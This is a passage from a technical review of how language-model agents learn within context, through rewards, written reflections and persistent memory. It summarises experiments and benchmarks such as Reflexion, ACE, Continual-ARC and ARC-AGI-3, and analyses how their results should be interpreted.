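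Changing what the model carried between attempts gives better evidence that the context matters. A version trained with only the raw record of earlier attempts solved 34.8% of the Sokoban puzzles, while one trained with only the reflections solved 56.4%. Before any such training, reflections did not help the same model, which solved 12.1% of the puzzles within three attempts with them and 12.9% with a plain prompt.

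The training also helped on tasks that the model had not practised. In a simulated household, LaMer learned to pick up, examine, clean and heat objects. It then succeeded 81.0% of the time at cooling an object, compared with 58.1% after ordinary training, and 50.2% of the time at placing two objects, compared with 36.0%. Training took about twice as long, because each attempt has to wait for the one before it.

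Two papers from 2026 extend this approach. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* keeps the full transcripts of all earlier episodes in context. *MAGE* trains agents against a varied population of agents and reports that the trained agents adapt to opponents they have not met before.

### Right or wrong, but no correction

Monea and colleagues studied models without any such training. In one of their tasks, the model has to assign each message from a bank customer to one of 77 categories. After each attempt, it receives feedback on whether it was right, but never the correct category, and then gets a new message. This is a contextual bandit, a bandit in which the best choice depends on the situation.

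The models hardly learned when their context included every earlier attempt. Wrong answers were a large part of the problem, because the models couldn't make good use of knowing that a category was wrong. They also explored too little.

Two methods solved these problems, both of which remove all wrong answers from the context. The first also raises the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. The second leaves the temperature unchanged but, for each new message, includes each past correct answer with a probability of only 10%, so the model reads a different selection every time. Language models are sensitive to such changes in a prompt, so their choices vary enough to keep them exploring. With the second method, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the bank messages rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. With the first, accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly before it recovered.

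Models of every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters improved, and the larger ones reached higher accuracy. The models still learned, but more slowly, when the researchers replaced the category names with meaningless labels. On a task with 150 categories, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 27.6%.

These gains depended on the rewards. Without them, or with all of them reversed, accuracy barely rose above its starting level. Reversing a random 10% of the rewards did little harm. But much of the effect came from the software using the rewards to choose what the model would read. The model received a list of correct answers, much like the solved examples in an ordinary prompt, except that it had found them itself.

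### Rewards as the only guide

*Reward Is Enough* puts as many past attempts in the prompt as will fit, good and bad, with their scores, and leaves the model to sort them. In one version, the prompt alternates between instructions to give a completely different answer and instructions to give one that will score higher. In another, the model chooses between these options.

GPT-4.1 played 100 Games of 24 in this way and scored its own steps. With the alternating instructions, it solved 90% of the games at least once within 50 attempts. It solved 49% with independent attempts, 47% with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, and 44% with Reflexion, which uses written reflections.

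The method also did well on more open-ended tasks. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini's best score averaged 88 out of 100 with the method, compared with 83 for Self-Refine and 75 for the best of several independent attempts. On a task that required short stories to include four unrelated sentences, a judging model preferred the method's stories to Reflexion's 59% of the time. The advantage was smaller in competition mathematics. The method raised Qwen3-32B's score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 22.5% to 46.7%, while Self-Refine reached 43.3%. With the model's reasoning mode on, Self-Refine did slightly better, scoring 83.3% to the method's 80.0%.

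Several experiments tested what caused the improvement. Performance dropped when all the rewards were set to zero and when the prompt kept only the last three attempts. It dropped much further when the instructions asked only for different answers and the prompt gave no rewards, so variety alone can't account for the improvement.

The strongest evidence comes from a task in which GPT-4.1 mini had to reproduce the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles. The papers were published after its training data ended. The reward was ROUGE recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the attempt. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, and Reflexion scored 0.46. The loop kept improving over many rounds and reached 0.59 within 200 rounds. The earlier attempts didn't contain the missing wording, so the information had to come from the scores. Some of the gain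 may come from padding, because recall doesn't penalise extra words.

The researchers also changed the reward labels on identical attempts and measured the effect on Qwen3-32B's attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier text to draw on. Of the 2,048 heads examined, 597 responded to the label, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Some gave more weight to attempts with high rewards and others to attempts with low ones. The labels clearly affect the model's attention, although this test doesn't show how much they change its next answer.

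### Majority vote as a reward

All these methods need a source of rewards, but many questions have no grader. Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *TR-ICRL*, instead use agreement among a model's own answers. The software first finds unanswered questions similar to the one the model has to answer. The model answers the first of these eight times, and the software treats the most common answer as correct. The software shows the model which of its answers were right or wrong by this standard, and the model comments on each. All of this goes into the context for the next similar question. At the end, the model answers the original question eight times, and the software takes the most common answer.

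TR-ICRL raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.9% to 18.8% on the 2024 AIME and from 34.8% to 55.3% on the easier American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Part of the gain comes from sampling many answers. On the AMC, selecting the best of 16 independent answers scored 43.4%, while TR-ICRL scored 53.0% after a single similar question.

Rewards based on a majority vote can be mostly correct even when the majority answer is usually wrong. On the 2024 AIME, the majority was right only 16.6% of the time, yet 71.7% of the rewards were correct. Jiang, Zuo and colleagues call this effect a "lucky reward". Suppose the model gives eight wrong answers, three of them the same and the other five all different. The software rewards the three matching answers by mistake but correctly rejects the other five.

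This argument is weaker than it looks because, when a model is right 7.9% of the time, a grader that rejected every answer would be correct about 92% of the time without helping the model tell good answers from bad. A better test is to change the rewards. In one comparison, accuracy was between 70% and 71.5% with the usual rewards and mostly below 69% with spurious ones, though the model still did better with spurious rewards than with no treatment. Both the rewards and the rest of the procedure therefore contributed to the improvement.

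Performance sometimes declined in later rounds as the context filled with conflicting material. On the easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored below its starting level after six rounds and after ten.

### Reversing the rewards

Kwon and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology tested whether the rewards themselves matter. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B 40 tasks each from ScienceWorld and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The prompt contained raw earlier attempts with true, reversed, random or no rewards. The model clearly outperformed independent attempts in all four conditions. It did slightly worse with reversed rewards than with true ones on the programming problems. Random or missing rewards made no detectable difference.

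However, these comparisons could have missed a moderate effect. On MBPP+, scores were 2.8 percentage points higher with true rewards than with random ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.2 to 9.8. On HumanEval+, the interval for the difference between true rewards and no rewards was −5.6 to 13.0 points.

In a second experiment, every condition used the same five attempts, so only the rewards differed. Six models each tried 30 problems from each of the two programming sets, which gave 360 pairs of model and problem. In 213 pairs, earlier attempts with true rewards did no better than independent attempts. In 133, they helped, but reversed or random rewards did at least as well. The remaining 14 pairs (3.9%) improved most with true rewards.

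The figure of 14 probably understates how useful the rewards were. If the three kinds of reward differed only by luck, true rewards should have done best in at least a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or about 49. The much lower count suggests many ties, for example on problems where every version got full marks, and a tie counts as an improvement that didn't depend on the rewards. When attempts accumulated over many rounds, about half of the improvement on MBPP+ did depend on true rewards.

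Kwon and colleagues also measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B repeated earlier attempts. They put ten programs in the prompt, had the model write 500 new ones, and counted those with the same structure as an earlier one. Some matches occur even when the prompt contains no programs, because the model tends to write similar solutions to the same problem.

| Prompt | Repeats of the worst attempt | Repeats of the best attempt | Repeats of any attempt |
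|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 16.3% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% | 34.3% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% | 30.5% |
| Attempts with all rewards set to 0 | 2.3% | 1.7% | about 27% |
| True rewards and an instruction to try something different | 2.4% | 2.3% | about 30% |

True rewards made the model repeat its best attempt more often and its worst attempt less often. But the model still produced its worst attempt more than three times as often as when it hadn't seen that attempt. The order of the attempts mattered more than the rewards. When the best attempt came last, the model repeated it 13.2% of the time instead of 3.0%.

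This tendency to copy helps explain why wrong answers hurt performance so much when Monea and colleagues kept every attempt in the context, and why removing those answers helped. Kwon and colleagues likewise found that prompts with the highest-scoring attempts did better than prompts with the lowest-scoring ones. In both cases, the rewards were more useful for choosing which attempts to include in the prompt than as information for the model.

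The copying doesn't seem to depend on whether the examples make sense. Programs with shuffled lines or a deliberate syntax error were about as useful in the prompt as intact ones. Attempts at a different problem were much less useful and halved the average score on MBPP+.

### Why the results conflict

*Reward Is Enough* and Kwon and colleagues both used ScienceWorld, but gave their models different reward information. In *Reward Is Enough*, the record includes a reward after each action, so the model can identify which action made progress. Kwon and colleagues used totals for whole episodes, which don't show which actions earned the reward.

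The controls and scoring also differ. *Reward Is Enough* set every reward to zero in one control, which labels good attempts as failures and may lead the model to abandon them. A drop in performance could therefore come from misleading rewards rather than missing ones. Another control, which asked only for different answers, changed the instructions as well as the rewards. Many of the paper's comparisons use the best score so far, which favours varied attempts, whereas Kwon and colleagues use the current attempt's score.

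Their own ScienceWorld test has a weakness too, because removing the rewards doesn't remove all the feedback. The record still includes the game's replies, such as a message that a sink is now running or that an action isn't valid, and a model can learn a lot from these. The programming tests are cleaner because the record contained only the model's code.

Model size is another possible explanation. Kwon and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and smaller commercial ones such as GPT-5 mini, and they note that models above 100 billion remain untested. But size can't explain everything, because Monea and colleagues found that rewards were essential for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Those models received feedback in words, and the software filtered it. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with labels such as "partial success", reversing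 them did lower performance. Small models may have trouble interpreting numerical scores.

Kwon and colleagues make a good case that small and mid-sized models mostly imitate when given raw attempts with numerical scores. Their results don't rule out learning from rewards in larger models, or in models trained to do so, like LaMer. The results on the abstract-writing task are hard to explain by imitation alone. Reversing the scores in that task would directly test whether a model learns from them, since one that does should get worse with practice.

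The raw record may be part of the problem. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the earlier programs with a written summary of what had gone wrong, the model repeated those programs only about 12% of the time, less often than when it had no record.

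## Language agents that write lessons for themselves

The written summaries that reduced copying in Kwon and colleagues' experiment are an example of reflection. An agent attempts a task and gets a result. A language model then writes down what went wrong and what to do differently, and the software adds this note to the context for the next attempt. The note can describe the mistake in a sentence or two, whereas a score of 0 shows only that the attempt failed. But the note has to be correct to help, and the model that writes it is usually the same one that made the mistake.

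### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known early version. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. The evaluator can be a language model, a set of tests or a simple rule. Another model then reads the attempt, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a new note. The memory holds only the latest one to three notes, because the models of the time couldn't read much text at once. The actor reads these notes and tries again, until the evaluator accepts an attempt.

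Some of the tasks came from ALFWorld, a text game set in a household. In one, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searched the drawers, then went to desk 1, which held a mug and a lamp. It picked up the mug but overlooked the lamp, then walked to desk 2 and tried twice to use a lamp that wasn't there. The agent wrote in its reflection that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and turned on the lamp.

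Half of this diagnosis was wrong. The order didn't matter, and the successful attempt took the mug first anyway. The useful part was the lamp's location, which the agent would otherwise have lost when the game restarted.

Shinn and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-3 up to 12 attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks. A simple rule ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. When the agent wrote reflections between attempts, it solved 130 tasks, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent that retried without writing anything. Both agents could retry, so retries alone don't explain the difference. The agent without reflections stopped improving after six or seven attempts and often acted as if it were holding an object that it had never picked up.

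The table shows results with GPT-4 on other tasks. HotPotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the remaining tasks are programming problems.

| Test | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, relevant text supplied | 68% | 80% |
| HotPotQA, agent searches Wikipedia | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, Rust, 50 hardest problems | 60.0% | 68.0% |
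| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Hard LeetCode problems, Python | 7.5% | 15.0% |

On the programming benchmarks, the agent wrote up to six tests of its own, then stopped revising its program and submitted it once it passed them. Bad tests explain the lower score on MBPP in Python, where 16.3% of the programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval in Python.

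### Feedback, retries and the written lesson

A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell whether its answer is right. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that without outside feedback, models struggled to correct their own answers to reasoning problems and sometimes did worse after revising them.

Reflexion's gains on HotPotQA don't contradict this, because a grader compared each answer with the correct one and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong. It therefore couldn't replace a correct answer with a wrong one, as a model without a grader can. Retrying alone didn't help, since agents without memory solved none of the questions they had failed the first time. When the agent was given the relevant text, adding a written reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points beyond the gain from showing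 it its last attempt. The reflections were therefore useful, but the agent also needed the grader to determine when to write them.

Shinn and colleagues separated the effect of testing from that of reflection on the 50 hard Rust problems.

| | No reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 60% (one attempt) | 52% |
| Tests written by the agent | 60% | 68% |

Only the combination of tests and reflection helped. Without tests, the agent couldn't determine when its program was correct, so it kept editing and did more harm than good. With tests but no reflection, it found errors but didn't fix them successfully. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so the experiment is suggestive, not conclusive, but it is consistent with Huang and colleagues' result. The model wrote the tests itself, but running them gave it information about the program that it couldn't generate on its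 own.

Researchers still disagree about how general the weakness is. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that models can correct themselves without outside feedback, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls the weakness a "blind spot" and looks for ways to address it. The dispute matters less for agents that can run a program or try an action than for models that have no outside feedback.

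Even good feedback doesn't guarantee a useful lesson. StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without reflection. Despite GPT-4's successes elsewhere, a Reflexion agent given 100 shopping requests on WebShop wrote unhelpful notes and did not improve, so the researchers stopped after four attempts. They concluded that reflection is a poor fit for tasks that need very varied exploration. Reflection's poor result on the Game of 24 in *Reward Is Enough* also suggests that a written lesson can narrow a search too soon.

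### Keeping notes for new tasks

Reflexion's notes help an agent retry the same task. Other agents from 2023 saved what they learned to use in later tasks. Voyager, which plays the building game Minecraft, saves working programs in a skill library and reuses them. ExpeL compares successful and failed attempts at many tasks and extracts general rules from them.

*CLIN* (2023) tested an agent with a persistent memory on the science game ScienceWorld. On repeated attempts at the same task, the agent scored 23 points higher than Reflexion. The memory also raised the agent's first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and by 13 on new tasks.

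A memory that lasts for many tasks keeps growing, so the agent needs a way to decide what to keep. One approach is to have the model rewrite all its notes after every task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this went badly. The paper tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, which uses this approach, on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving simulated email, files and other applications. After 60 steps, the notes contained 18,282 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored with no notes.

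ACE avoids full rewrites by keeping notes as a list of separate items. Each item contains a piece of advice, an identifier, and counts of how often the agent has marked it as helpful or harmful. One model attempts a task and marks the items that helped or misled it. Another examines the attempt and draws lessons from it. A third turns those lessons into a few new or revised items. An ordinary program then merges these into the list and removes items that nearly duplicate another's meaning. Because each update changes only a few items, a bad update can't erase thousands of words of good advice at once, though it can still add bad advice.

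DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles, so the agent wasn't copying lessons from a stronger model. It averaged 42.4% on AppWorld without notes, and 59.4% after practising on training tasks with access to the correct answers. Without those answers it still reached 57.2%, because it could learn from whether its code ran successfully.

ACE also beat Dynamic Cheatsheet when both learned during the test, scoring 59.5% against 51.9%. But that version of ACE started with notes from the training tasks, and without them it scored 56.1%. If Dynamic Cheatsheet also started without such notes, ACE's advantage was about 4 points instead of nearly 8.

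The method depends heavily on feedback. In one financial task, the model had to label items in company reports with one of 139 categories, and in another it had to apply financial formulas. The table shows the model's accuracy when it learned during the test.

| Method | Labelling reports | Applying formulas |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, correct answers given | 74.2% | 69.5% |
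| Dynamic Cheatsheet, no correct answers | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| ACE, correct answers given | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| ACE, no correct answers | 67.3% | 78.5% |

Without the correct answers, both methods made labelling worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unreliable feedback fills the notes with misleading advice. The problem Huang and colleagues described then lasts longer, because a model that wrongly approves its own answer also saves the mistake for the next question. But ACE scored well on formulas without correct answers, so they aren't always necessary.

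*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) argues that ACE's fixed procedure for writing notes is a limitation. Its method lets agents revise the procedure as well as the notes. The paper reports that this method trains 13.6 times faster than ACE and needs 4.8 times fewer practice attempts.

### Comparing notes with a fresh start

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much memory adds by running each agent both with its memory and with a fresh start on every task. Its six domains include database queries, sales forecasting and poker, and the tasks within each domain share some hidden structure. The database, for example, has obscure column names and stores some prices in cents and others in dollars. An agent that works this out early can answer later questions with fewer queries.

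Their measure of learning is

gain = (reward with memory − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without),

where each reward is an average per task. On the database questions, the coding agent Claude Code averaged about 0.205 with a fresh start each time and 0.551 with memory. The maximum was 1, so its gain was 0.346 / 0.795, or about 44%. It had closed a little under half the distance to a perfect score.

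The next table gives average gains across all six domains and the cost of a complete run. Mem0 automatically stores memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. A notepad holds notes that the model itself writes and updates.

| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
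| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Keeping the full history worked at least as well as nearly every system designed to manage memory. Mem0 matched the full history's gain but had a lower overall reward. The task sequences were fairly short, with 12 to 120 tasks each. At that length, summarizing the history loses information for little benefit, but these results don't show what happens when the history is far too long to read.

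*RevengeBench* (2026) reports a similar result on a different problem, in which a model experiments with a game-playing program to work out its rules. When the software cleared the conversation after each round but kept the model's notes, GPT-5 closed 67.2% of the initial gap between its predictions and the program's actions. When the software kept both the notes and the conversation, GPT-5 closed 71.9%. Three other models also did slightly better with the conversation.

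The results behind the averages differed greatly between tasks. In sales forecasting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 learned more with a notepad than with the full history, perhaps because a few stable growth rates covered most of what it needed. In poker, the model did much worse with the notepad, earning a total of only 115, compared with about 317 when it started afresh each time.

### A test with returning puzzles

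*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests separately whether memory helps with familiar tasks and with new ones. The tasks come from ARC, a collection of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. The agent sees each of 25 puzzles eight times over 200 rounds, with long gaps before some of them return. When a puzzle returns, its rule stays the same but the grid is new, so the agent can't reuse an old answer.

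The agent can buy up to eight demonstrations of the rule in each round. A demonstration costs one point, a wrong answer costs one point, and failing to solve the puzzle costs 16. If U₀ is the average cost for an agent that starts afresh every time and U is the average cost with memory, the saving is

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀.

An agent whose average cost falls from 8 points to 2 has a saving of 0.75. The table gives savings on new grids for the 25 familiar puzzles. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger one, both ran in a harness, the software that turns a model into an agent and manages its memory.

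| What carries over | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, with the harness's usual instructions | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Notes, with expert instructions | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Demonstrations the agent has already bought | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| A tested program for each puzzle | 0.65 | 0.81 |

With the usual instructions, writing notes saved less than automatically showing the agent its old demonstrations. The expert instructions told the agent to write a program for each puzzle, check it against the demonstrations, store it and reuse it. GLM-5.3 Flash could do this very well with those instructions, and so could GPT-6 Luna, which saved between 0.62 and 0.72 in three harnesses. Both agents could keep useful notes, but they hadn't worked out what was worth keeping without the expert instructions.

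Qwen3.5-9B needed more help. Even with GLM-5.3 Flash as the teacher writing its notes, the saving was only 0.01 when the teacher alone had expert instructions, but rose to 0.34 when both models had them.

None of the notes produced a measurable saving on 100 unfamiliar puzzles, although the puzzles share many basic operations. Lenton and colleagues also trained Qwen's weights to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash, which saved 0.57 on familiar puzzles and 0.29 on unfamiliar ones. The trained model solved 47 to 52 of the unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 13 to 26 before training, or 22 to 33 with expert instructions. Part of the improvement, but not all, came from learning to use the harness.

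This is good evidence that remembering solutions is different from becoming a better solver. It is weaker evidence that notes can't help with both, because most of the runs used small models and a grid puzzle has a neat rule that fits in a program. On ScienceWorld, CLIN's notes did help with new tasks.

Two more benchmarks test for such transfer between tasks. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTCL* that most existing tests focus on retrieving facts from long conversations or documents. They want agents to accumulate useful experience across a stream of tasks without interference from irrelevant experience. According to Lenton and colleagues, tests of this kind repeat a whole stream or an earlier task within it, but don't change the repeated tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* has five domains with 100 related subtasks each. Working through the subtasks in order generally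 helped, although the benefit varied greatly between models and domains.

### How notes fail

Some failures happen before the agent reads a note. In Continual-ARC, GLM-5.3 Flash recorded a correct rule in words for every puzzle, but the harness showed it only six notes and selected them before receiving the puzzle, so the relevant rule reached the model on 40 of 154 returns. In another harness, the notes always reached the model but contained only general advice that did not change its costs. A third harness never moved anything into its long-term memory.

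Saving more doesn't necessarily help. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes agent memory research that Anthropic published in November 2026. One older model saved 413 files, while a newer one saved 10 and got much further. The newer model recorded plans and rules it had tested, instead of information it could already see. An older model scored 0.364 in one experiment and 0.641 once its instructions were spelled out more fully, but stronger models often did better with broad goals than with detailed rules.

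A wrong note can keep causing errors once it reaches the agent. One agent in Anthropic's research kept going the wrong way because of an incorrect note about a location. The agent's own experience was not enough to correct the mistake, which was eventually found by a separate process that reviewed past activity between sessions.

Asawa and colleagues describe an agent that revised its beliefs too readily while forecasting furniture sales over five years. After scoring 0.945 out of 1, it decided that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, so it predicted that they would stay between 227 and 230. Its next score was 0.936. It then decided that it had underestimated sales of the same product and predicted growth of about 16% a year, from 321 to 580. Each lesson may have fitted the latest result, but the agent forgot what it had learned about long-term demand.

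A lesson can also be correct for one kind of task and harmful for another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repair code. They tested each proposed skill before saving it and retrieved it only for tasks from the same family. With the same skills and completed tasks, this raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816.

In 27 further comparisons, the separated memory beat a single shared memory by 0.063 and an agent with a fixed memory by 0.055. The shared memory therefore did slightly worse than the fixed one. The skills had passed their tests, but a test on one family of tasks can't show where else a skill will do harm.

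Several agents writing to one memory can also lose information. In a contract analysis task from Anthropic's research, agents that updated the same table at the same time kept only 41 of 57 required facts. Notes with a separate page for each contract, and the terms copied word for word, contained all 57.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) groups such problems into four kinds. Compression loses detail, interference mixes up unrelated memories, revision goes wrong when facts change, and maintenance can introduce new errors. The decline can be hard to notice because an agent may still write fluent replies while its memory deteriorates. It can occur even when the model's weights are frozen, so reliability depends on the whole system and not just on the model.

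Some designers try to avoid these problems by storing programs instead of prose. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that plays unfamiliar games. Its predecessor compressed 2,416 written memories into 106. The newer agent keeps most of its memory as code, which it can rerun and check against a record of the game. A program may still contain a wrong rule, but the error is easier to find than one in a vague sentence because the program's predictions fail.

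### Sessions without a reset

Besides notes, an agent leaves behind files, conversation and half-finished work that can also affect the next task. Romain Froger and colleagues studied this in *No Reset* (2026), which Voss describes in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (2026). They turned two existing tests, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks with no clean start in between. Agents that had done well on separate tasks became less reliable as old material and earlier mistakes accumulated.

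The proposed solution is to train agents by reinforcement learning on whole sequences of tasks, so that they learn how an action in one task affects later ones. The training also helped with kinds of task the agents had not practised. Duan and colleagues' 2016 networks learned to use their memory in much the same way.

Erasing everything also removes what was useful, so it may not be a solution. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long data analysis projects and reset their working environment once, partway through. The reset helped on tasks where the agents had been doing badly and hurt on tasks where they had been doing well. But the researchers sorted the tasks by accuracy on the same turns they then compared. A task that went badly through bad luck would tend to go better on any second run, so chance probably explains part of this pattern.

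The same study found that agents took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request as a project went on. They relied more on earlier work and checked less, which gave early errors more time to spread.

A partial reset can keep the notes and discard the rest. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) ran a coding agent for tens of hours. After a few hours the agent became less active and often fell into idle loops, even though the software summarised the conversation whenever it grew too long. Restarting the session every hour helped. Five minutes before each restart, the software prompted the agent to update its memory files, which the next session could read.

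Removing old material may matter more than adding notes. In 2025, Anthropic reported that combining a memory tool with automatic removal of old search results and similar material improved performance on an internal search test by 39%. According to Voss, the removal alone accounted for 29 percentage points of that improvement.

How much an agent gains from keeping earlier work also depends on how much time it has. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared agents that kept their work between research tasks with agents that started afresh. Keeping it helped most when time or computing power was limited. With more of either, the agents that started afresh partly caught up by working longer on each task. Some agents with memory applied old lessons too broadly and stopped looking for alternatives. Others found a good solution early, then replaced it because of unreliable test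 results.

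## Learning the rules of unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based computer games with no stated rules or goals. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by taking actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released it in March 2026 and describes it in a technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Several groups have since run the same model on the same games with different kinds of memory. Their results show how much an agent's performance can depend on what it retains between moves.

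### The games and the score

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action or select a cell. Nothing changes until it acts. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols. A language model receives a short prompt telling it that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn.

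ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games that anyone can play, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for the foundation's annual competition. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Their results also supply the baseline for scoring. If the median person among those who finished a level took h actions, and the agent took a, the agent's score for the level is

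S = min(1.15, h/a)².

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. An agent that finishes in 25 has an efficiency of 20/25 = 0.8, so it scores 0.8², or 64%. An agent that takes 40 actions scores 25%. At five times the human figure, the software stops the attempt. The cap of 1.15 limits the reward for finding a shortcut. Without it, an agent that finished this level in two actions would score 10,000%. (By the formula, the highest possible score for a level is 1.15², or about 132%, although the report's text gives it as 115%.)

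Later levels count for more. For an agent that finishes k of a game's n levels, the score for the game is

E = min(1 + 2 + … + k, S₁ + 2S₂ + … + kSₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

If the agent matches the baseline on the first two levels of a five-level game, scores 64% on the third and never finishes the fourth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.64) / 15, or 32.8%. The benchmark score is the average of its scores on all games.

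A score of 100% is well above typical human play, because the baseline excludes people who didn't finish the level and squaring increases the penalty for wasted actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Why the score reflects learning during play

The action count includes experiments as well as the moves that carry out a plan. Suppose two players each need 12 actions to reach an exit once they understand a level. One uses 8 actions to learn how the level works, and the other uses 28. With a baseline of 20 actions, the first scores 100% and the second 25%. Luck helps little, because the designers required every level after the first to remain unsolved after a million steps of random play.

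Still, the score can't fully separate learning from good guessing, because a model that has read about thousands of games may guess many rules correctly. The foundation tried to avoid similarities with existing games. It also checked for similarities among its own games by testing whether a single short program could solve two of them.

Another concern is that training on similar games might raise scores on ARC-AGI-3. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on earlier ARC puzzles, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' usual colour numbering, which the prompt had not mentioned. This suggests that its training data contained many such puzzles. However, the OmniRL experiments showed that training on many worlds can also produce a network that learns new ones. A more direct test of whether a model learns during a game is to change what it remembers. A model that relied only on guesses from its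 training would perform about as well after forgetting what happened earlier in the game.

### From 0.5% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the semi-private games, the highest of four leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model because the foundation ran it in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations, using features built by the model's developer.

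In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, and the foundation confirmed the result, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The foundation published its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the scores in the last three rows of this table.

| Model | Results from | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
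|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Entries in the foundation's competition have to run offline with limited computing power. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

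### The same model with a better memory

OpenAI looked into the July result because GPT-5.6 Sol had done well at other games, including Pokémon FireRed. It found that the official harness limited the model's memory in two ways. After each action, the harness discarded the private reasoning that led to it, so on the next turn the model could read only its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

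Suppose the model works out that selecting a yellow tile rotates every block in the same row, and plans four moves starting with that tile. If it writes down only the first move, it has to work out the rule and the other three moves again on the next turn. Much later, the harness also deletes the observation that revealed the rule.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning in context, and instead of deleting old messages it used compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much output because it no longer had to interpret the game again on every turn. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

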